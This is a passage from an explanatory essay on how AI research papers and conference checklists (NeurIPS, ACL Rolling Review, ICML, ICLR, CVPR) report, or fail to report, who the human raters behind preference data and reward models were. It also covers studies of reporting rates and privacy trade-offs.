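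Of those 20 papers, 18 gave the number of images or other samples that people judged, but only four said how many ratings each one received. None reported how often the judges agreed. Most also left out what the judges earned and how the researchers had screened them. A separate trial by Otani and colleagues shows why readers need to know about screening. On a five-point scale of how real an image looked, workers who only had to be adults with a good record on Mechanical Turk gave Stable Diffusion's images an average of 3.81. When the researchers also required workers to be in an English-speaking country, the average fell to 2.83 and agreement rose.

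This count covers people who evaluate finished models, not people whose choices become a reward. It also predates PickScore and the HPS series. None of these surveys measures how often papers on image methods describe the people behind such scores, or how often those descriptions are correct. *Towards General Preference Alignment* mixes up the two HPD datasets, so such errors do occur, but one example doesn't show whether they are common.

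The same gap exists for language methods that reuse data. Of the four method papers compared earlier, only the KTO paper warned that its raters were unrepresentative, but four well-known papers can't establish a rate. The surveys also don't report how often researchers who use AI feedback identify the model that gave the ratings and the people who wrote its instructions. A question about the number of raters doesn't apply to those researchers' papers, so the count may exclude them even when they describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

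Researchers could close much of this gap by randomly sampling method papers and examining each training dataset separately. They would record whether people or a model supplied the ratings, whether the paper's authors collected them, and what the paper says about the source. They would also have to follow each citation, because papers that reuse Anthropic's dialogues don't all cite the study with the worker survey.

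## What conferences and reviewers ask authors to report

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which can require authors to answer questions before reviewers see a paper. Smart and colleagues found that most papers on value alignment name no specific group whose values a model should follow, so a compulsory question about raters could change what many papers report. Conferences already have rules about how researchers treat study participants, but they less often ask who the participants were, and many of their questions don't apply to ratings that someone else collected.

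### Rules for ordinary papers

NeurIPS (2026) requires every main-track paper to include a completed checklist. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) includes the form with its answers. Two of the 16 questions concern research participants. In one, authors state whether they include the full instructions to participants, screenshots where applicable, and details of pay. In the other, they state whether they describe the risks to participants and any approval by an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people. Authors can answer yes to both without giving the number of raters, their countries or their languages.

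NeurIPS also expects researchers to pay at least the minimum wage, but its checklist uses the minimum wage in "the country of the data collector", while its Code of Ethics uses the one in the region where the work takes place. A German team that hires raters in Bangladesh could arrive at two different minimums. Readers can't check whether the team followed the Code without knowing where the raters worked, and no checklist question covers that.

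The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where many language researchers publish, go further. ACL Rolling Review, their shared reviewing system, has a checklist with five questions for authors who used human annotators. Four cover instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, and ethics approval. The fifth is whether they reported the "basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotator population". According to the guidance, self-reported characteristics are preferable to ones that researchers inferred.

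The same guidance recommends a data statement that also describes the population the data "is intended to represent". Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing whose preferences a model should follow. An author who applied it to preference data would have to decide whether the raters represented the public, users, or only the research team. But the recommendation is easy to miss, and it refers to the people who wrote a text, not the people who rated it.

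ACL authors may answer "No" if they give a reason or supply the missing information on the form, and a "No" is not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review does reject papers without review when authors systematically fail to point to the information or explain its absence, and it may do so when answers are misleading. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), accepted papers include the completed form as an appendix, starting with EMNLP 2025.

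ICML requires an impact statement, which doesn't count toward the page limit. Authors whose work has only the usual consequences of machine learning research may copy a standard text, which mentions possible consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Authors can also use the statement to disclose limits in their data, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO by warning that their raters were unrepresentative. But others who train on the same ratings can satisfy the rule without mentioning the raters. ICML's *Research Ethics* calls for evidence that researchers followed their institution's approval procedures for human subjects, but not for information about who the subjects were.

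ICLR, another large machine learning conference, recommends but does not require an ethics statement in its guidelines for papers submitted in September 2026. The suggested topics include human subjects and bias, as they did a year earlier. The guidelines require authors to disclose how they used AI, but not to describe the people whose ratings trained the model.

| Rules | Instructions and pay | Ethics approval | Who the raters were |
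|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main-track checklist | Yes | Yes | No question |
| ACL Rolling Review, checklist | Yes | Yes | Demographics and geography |
| ICML, impact statement and ethics rules | No question | Yes | No question |
| ICLR, author guidelines | No question | Optional statement | No question |

Image researchers often publish at computer vision conferences. In its 2025 guidelines, CVPR expected authors to take care with data from human subjects and noted that many institutions require approval. For 2026, it urged authors to consult its ethics guidelines. ECCV, another vision conference, asks authors to consider whether human-derived data could identify people and whether those people consented. These rules protect the people behind the data, but authors can follow them without reporting whose taste an aesthetic score reflects.

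CVPR made one disclosure mandatory in 2026, a form on computing resources such as processor use and training time. A separate committee reads it, reviewers never see it, and the answers don't affect acceptance. A similar form could collect basic facts about raters from everyone who submits to a conference. Authors with a small or narrow pool of raters could then report it without hurting their chances of acceptance.

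### Rules for new datasets

NeurIPS has a separate track for evaluations and datasets, with stricter rules. In May 2026, its chairs announced that every dataset submission must now include information on limitations, biases and intended use (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Authors put this information in a Croissant file, a standard machine-readable description that accompanies the data.

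NeurIPS also requires authors to describe how annotation worked, including the instructions, the quality checks and, where available, the agreement between annotators. Authors must also describe the "human teams, synthetic agents and platforms" that did the work. NeurIPS may reject submissions that leave these fields empty.

NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for filling in the file, gives more specific guidance. Authors should report the annotators' institutional affiliations, language background and location. If they used crowdworkers, they should add the platform, screening criteria and pay. They should also describe the annotators' actual demographics, for instance that most came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and had higher education, rather than write that the dataset may contain demographic bias.

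By this standard, a general assurance of diversity is not enough. Google would have to support its brief remark about diversity in the data work for Gemini with figures. HPD v2 would have to state where its contractors lived and what languages they spoke. Pick-a-Pic would have to collect some background information on its users or list the lack of it as a limitation.

Another field lists the datasets from which a new one derives, because "inherited biases or restrictions travel with the data", according to the guidance for the NeurIPS editor. For a mixture like HPSv3's training pairs, it would list each earlier dataset. The rules also cover processed versions of existing data, such as the cleaned copy of UltraFeedback that Hong and colleagues used.

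These rules apply only to papers in the dataset track. A team that collects new ratings to demonstrate a training method can submit to the main track, where NeurIPS expects answers to the ordinary checklist and only encourages standardized metadata. The rules also don't cover reward models. Image researchers usually download a finished scorer, such as PickScore, while the file that describes the raters stays with the dataset. A team that releases a scorer has to document it as a new asset, but the checklist guidance on new assets mentions training, license and limitations, not raters.

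### Ratings that somebody else collected

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) reports that about 9% of papers at recent meetings of NeurIPS and AAAI (a general AI conference) indicate that the researchers collected original data from people. The other papers include those whose authors trained models on existing ratings. These authors can answer "not applicable" to both questions about human participants on the NeurIPS checklist.

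Rafailov and colleagues dealt directly with the volunteers who checked DPO's results but took the ratings that trained their models from elsewhere. The checklist makes the same distinction, which may help explain why they described the volunteers but not the raters.

Eldagla and colleagues provide a recent example. In their November 2026 paper, they wanted to separate what raters have in common from what is particular to each person. They give a response's reward for user u as

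r_u = e · V(w + δ_u).

Here e is a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, and V contains a few basic directions of preference. All users share the weights w, and δ_u is user u's departure from them. The researchers fitted this model to ratings from PRISM and Community Alignment. On Community Alignment, setting every δ_u to zero changed prediction accuracy by −0.0007, which is indistinguishable from no change. The method can detect personal differences when they are large. On artificial data with 60 users, a user's own fitted reward predicted their choices with an accuracy 0.40 higher than another user's reward did. On both real datasets, that difference was about zero.

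Eldagla and colleagues answered "not applicable" to the questions on crowdsourcing and ethics approval because the datasets' creators had collected and released the ratings. That answer is correct under the rules, but their paper is about how much people's preferences differ, so the result depends on which people they studied. From Community Alignment, they kept only English data and users with at least 50 usable comparisons, then sampled 200 of those users. The full dataset has many more raters, and most of its comparisons are in other languages, so even a complete description of it by its creators would not describe these 200 users. Because the sampled users all used English and made many comparisons, they might disagree with each other less than the full pool does.

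The paper briefly introduces the raters when it discusses earlier work. It gives the right number of participants for PRISM but calls Community Alignment a "five-country, 15,000-participant study". The 15,000 people answered a separate YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues. That is about four times the number of people who rated responses for the dataset and 75 times the number in the sample.

The researchers are much more precise where the checklist has a direct question. They list the licenses for both datasets, including the different terms for PRISM's human-written prompts and its model responses. Under a question about language models, they name the version of Claude that wrote the responses for the 60 invented users, but the checklist has no question that requires the same precision about the 200 real users.

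Because of that question about language models, NeurIPS authors must describe their use of a model if having it rate responses is a central part of their method, while authors who download human ratings have no equivalent duty. It's less clear what authors should do if they download ratings that a model produced for somebody else, as users of UltraFeedback do.

Under the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, authors are already expected to assess and communicate how well their datasets represent the intended population, whether they collect the data or choose existing data. They also need concrete evidence for claims of diverse or universal representation. In principle, then, a researcher who trains a model on Anthropic's dialogues and calls it aligned with human preferences would be expected to tell readers something about whom the raters represent.

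The checklist has only one question about the Code, which is whether the research conforms to it. Eldagla and colleagues answered yes, explaining that they had used public datasets, collected no new human data, released no model weights and preserved anonymity. They didn't mention representativeness, and the question doesn't prompt authors to address it.

The ACL Rolling Review checklist handles reuse somewhat better. One set of questions covers datasets and other materials that authors "use or create", and includes documentation of the demographic groups represented, though the guidance again mentions the people who wrote the text rather than those who rated it. Under the checklist, researchers should also cite a dataset's creators and state which version they used, so users of UltraFeedback should cite the people who produced the scores as well as those who converted them into pairs. It's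 less clear whether the questions about annotators apply to reused ratings. Their heading refers to authors who used human annotators, but the consent question covers anyone "whose data you're using/curating".

One more question would remove most of this uncertainty: who or what supplied the ratings used in training, and which of them did the authors keep? Eldagla and colleagues could have answered in one sentence that their ratings came from 1,029 PRISM participants and 200 English-language users of Community Alignment. Researchers who prefer to leave this description to dataset creators could cite the paper that describes the raters.

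### Whether a checklist changes what authors write

The best evidence on this comes from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who studied papers published at ACL conferences and in an associated journal between 2018 and 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and found 1,995 candidates, of which 1,603 contained annotation work they could analyze. They counted each annotation task separately, because one paper may use students for one task and crowdworkers for another, for a total of 2,667 tasks.

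For each task, they recorded 26 kinds of information. Doing this by hand for 41 papers cost an estimated €6,300 in staff time, so the full set would have cost more than €200,000 at the same rate. They used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro instead, for €8,300. On the hand-checked papers, its answers matched the final human labels 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately agreed 79.2% of the time.

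| Information | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Researchers typically report that they hired crowdworkers, but not whether those workers spoke the language well or had practiced the task. They also often omit pay and demographics. For the 72 tasks in the hand-checked papers, researchers never reported the annotators' political orientation. Those who studied hate speech, bias and other socially sensitive subjects reported language background slightly more often, but their reporting was no better overall.

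The two highest rates need some caution because people who read the same paper agreed least on matters that required interpretation, including recruitment and expertise. They agreed much more on pay and demographics, which authors either state or leave out. The rates for training and language proficiency, though low, may still be too high for the field as a whole, since searching for annotation terms favors papers that emphasize annotation. However, a comparison with a random sample from the same conferences found only modest differences, in both directions.

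To test the effect of the ACL checklist, Kunilovskaya and colleagues gave each task a score:

score = items reported / items applicable.

They then fitted an interrupted time series, a model that allows a trend to change at a particular date. In outline, it is

average score = a + b · time + c · (2022 or later) + d · (time since 2022).

The coefficient c measures a sudden jump in 2022, and d measures a change in the yearly rate of improvement. Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, modestly in 2022, and then more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement from the checklist.

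A change in the mix of papers may explain some of the slowdown, but not all of it. Researchers increasingly use people to evaluate model outputs, and they report less about these tasks than about annotation for new datasets. But scores leveled off at about the same time for both kinds of task. Kunilovskaya and colleagues think the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. It was based on one that NeurIPS introduced in 2021, which could have influenced authors a year earlier.

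The date of the change is also less clear than assumed in the model. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) explains that authors had previously followed separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility, so the test compares an older set of forms with a newer one. A small effect would also be hard to detect with only four years on either side of the change.

The score is also a poor measure of whether authors identify their raters, because it counts demographic items only for tasks that involve subjective language or social meaning. Suppose ten general items apply to a task and the authors report six of them, for a score of 60%. If the task counts as subjective, five demographic items are added, and the score falls to 40% if the authors report none of them. For other tasks, reporting the annotators' ages and countries doesn't change the score. The ACL question on demographics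 could therefore have had a real effect on reporting without changing the average score much.

Authors may also have answered the checklist without changing their papers, because they can put missing information on the form itself. Reviewers could read the form, but before EMNLP 2025 it was not part of the published paper. Readers, including researchers who study published papers, would therefore miss any description of the annotators that appeared only on the form.

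McKee found that fewer than one in four of the NeurIPS and AAAI papers with original human data confirmed independent ethical review, even though conference rules are much clearer about ethical review than about demographics. This is a reason not to expect too much of a form that accepts "No" as an answer. The new NeurIPS rules for datasets allow a better test, since missing information can now lead to rejection. Researchers could compare preference datasets from before and after 2026, checking separately whether authors report their annotators' location and language.

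These figures don't apply directly to preference optimization. Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered all kinds of annotation, such as labeling grammar, but no papers from the main machine learning or vision conferences. They also stress that a missing detail doesn't mean the work was careless. A team may have trained its annotators well and not mentioned it.

### The privacy objection

Demographic questions can put annotators' privacy or safety at risk. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that calls for more information "should not pressure authors to collect sensitive personal data" when that is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate. For socially sensitive tasks, they still recommend reporting age, gender, nationality, country of residence and political orientation, but only if these could affect the judgments and annotators' privacy and consent are respected.

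Small pools make it difficult to report demographics without identifying raters. In the survey of InstructGPT's raters, seven of the ten nationalities apparently had one respondent each. A coworker might easily have recognized the only Uruguayan or Zimbabwean on the team. OpenAI's researchers limited the risk by making the survey voluntary and anonymous and by reporting each characteristic separately. If they had published one row per person, anyone who recognized a rater by nationality would also have learned that rater's age, gender and education.

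More detailed data are also more useful for research. To find out whether left-leaning and right-leaning raters produce different rewards, researchers have to link each rating to its rater's politics. That link could also expose a rater's views on religion or sexuality through their choices. Replacing names with codes reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, especially when raters write their own prompts and mention details of their lives. A large pool offers better protection because more people share each combination of traits.

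Conference rules give teams another reason not to ask raters about sensitive traits. NeurIPS asks dataset authors to list every sensitive category in their data, including age, culture and religious beliefs, and to describe the legal and ethical basis for including it. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to point out protected information, such as political views. These precautions are reasonable, but a team that never asks its raters about religion has nothing to justify, even though the raters' religious beliefs may affect their judgments.

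The privacy objection is strongest for sensitive traits in small groups, and it doesn't justify leaving out the number of raters, the hiring platform, the instructions or, for a large pool, the countries where raters lived. None of these identifies anyone, and the task and instructions sometimes predict a reward better than demographics do. Researchers can often protect raters by reporting totals, leaving out very small categories and letting people decline to answer. They can also limit themselves to traits plausibly connected to the task, such as political views when raters judge answers about elections but not when they judge computer code.

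### What reviewers check

Reviewers can ask for information that no form covers, and how likely they are to do so depends partly on their instructions. NeurIPS gives dataset reviewers an automated report on each Croissant file, but also tells them to judge for themselves whether authors have documented biases and limitations adequately. They should report serious omissions to the area chair, who oversees the reviews. Authors can fix minor ones during the discussion. A reviewer who sees an empty field for biases therefore has a clear reason to ask who the raters were.

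Other conferences push authors less to report these details. ACL reviewers treat the checklist as one factor among several. ICML reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review over bias or poor documentation, but the ethics reviewers can't reject it, and program chairs do so only in extreme cases. An unrepresentative pool of raters would rarely count as one. It bears more on whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, which ordinary reviewers have to judge.

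Reviewers may not see how a paper describes its data, because researchers often put that description in an appendix, and neither ICML nor ICLR requires reviewers to read appendices. Ouyang and colleagues put the survey of InstructGPT's raters in an appendix, and the errors about the HPD datasets in later image papers were in appendices too. A reviewer who reads only the main text could miss a good description, a wrong one, or the lack of any. ICML tells authors to put anything critical to the evaluation of a paper in the main text, and a sentence on who supplied the ratings would take up little of the eight pages allowed.

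ICLR publishes the reviews of all submissions, including rejected ones. NeurIPS and ICML publish reviews of accepted papers and let authors decide whether to publish reviews of rejected ones. For papers submitted to ICLR in September 2026, anyone with an account could also post public questions under their own name between October 29 and November 11, before the conference made its decisions. A reader could have used this period to ask authors whose preferences a new method used.

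Since 2026, ICML has also published the version of each accepted paper that reviewers first read. If a description of the raters appears only in the final version, readers can check whether a reviewer asked for it. ICLR's archive is better for measuring how often reviewers raise the subject, because it isn't limited to accepted papers. Any such count should separate questions about whether the ratings are reliable, such as how many people rated each response or how often they agreed, from questions about whose preferences the model learned, such as where the raters came from or whom they were supposed to represent.
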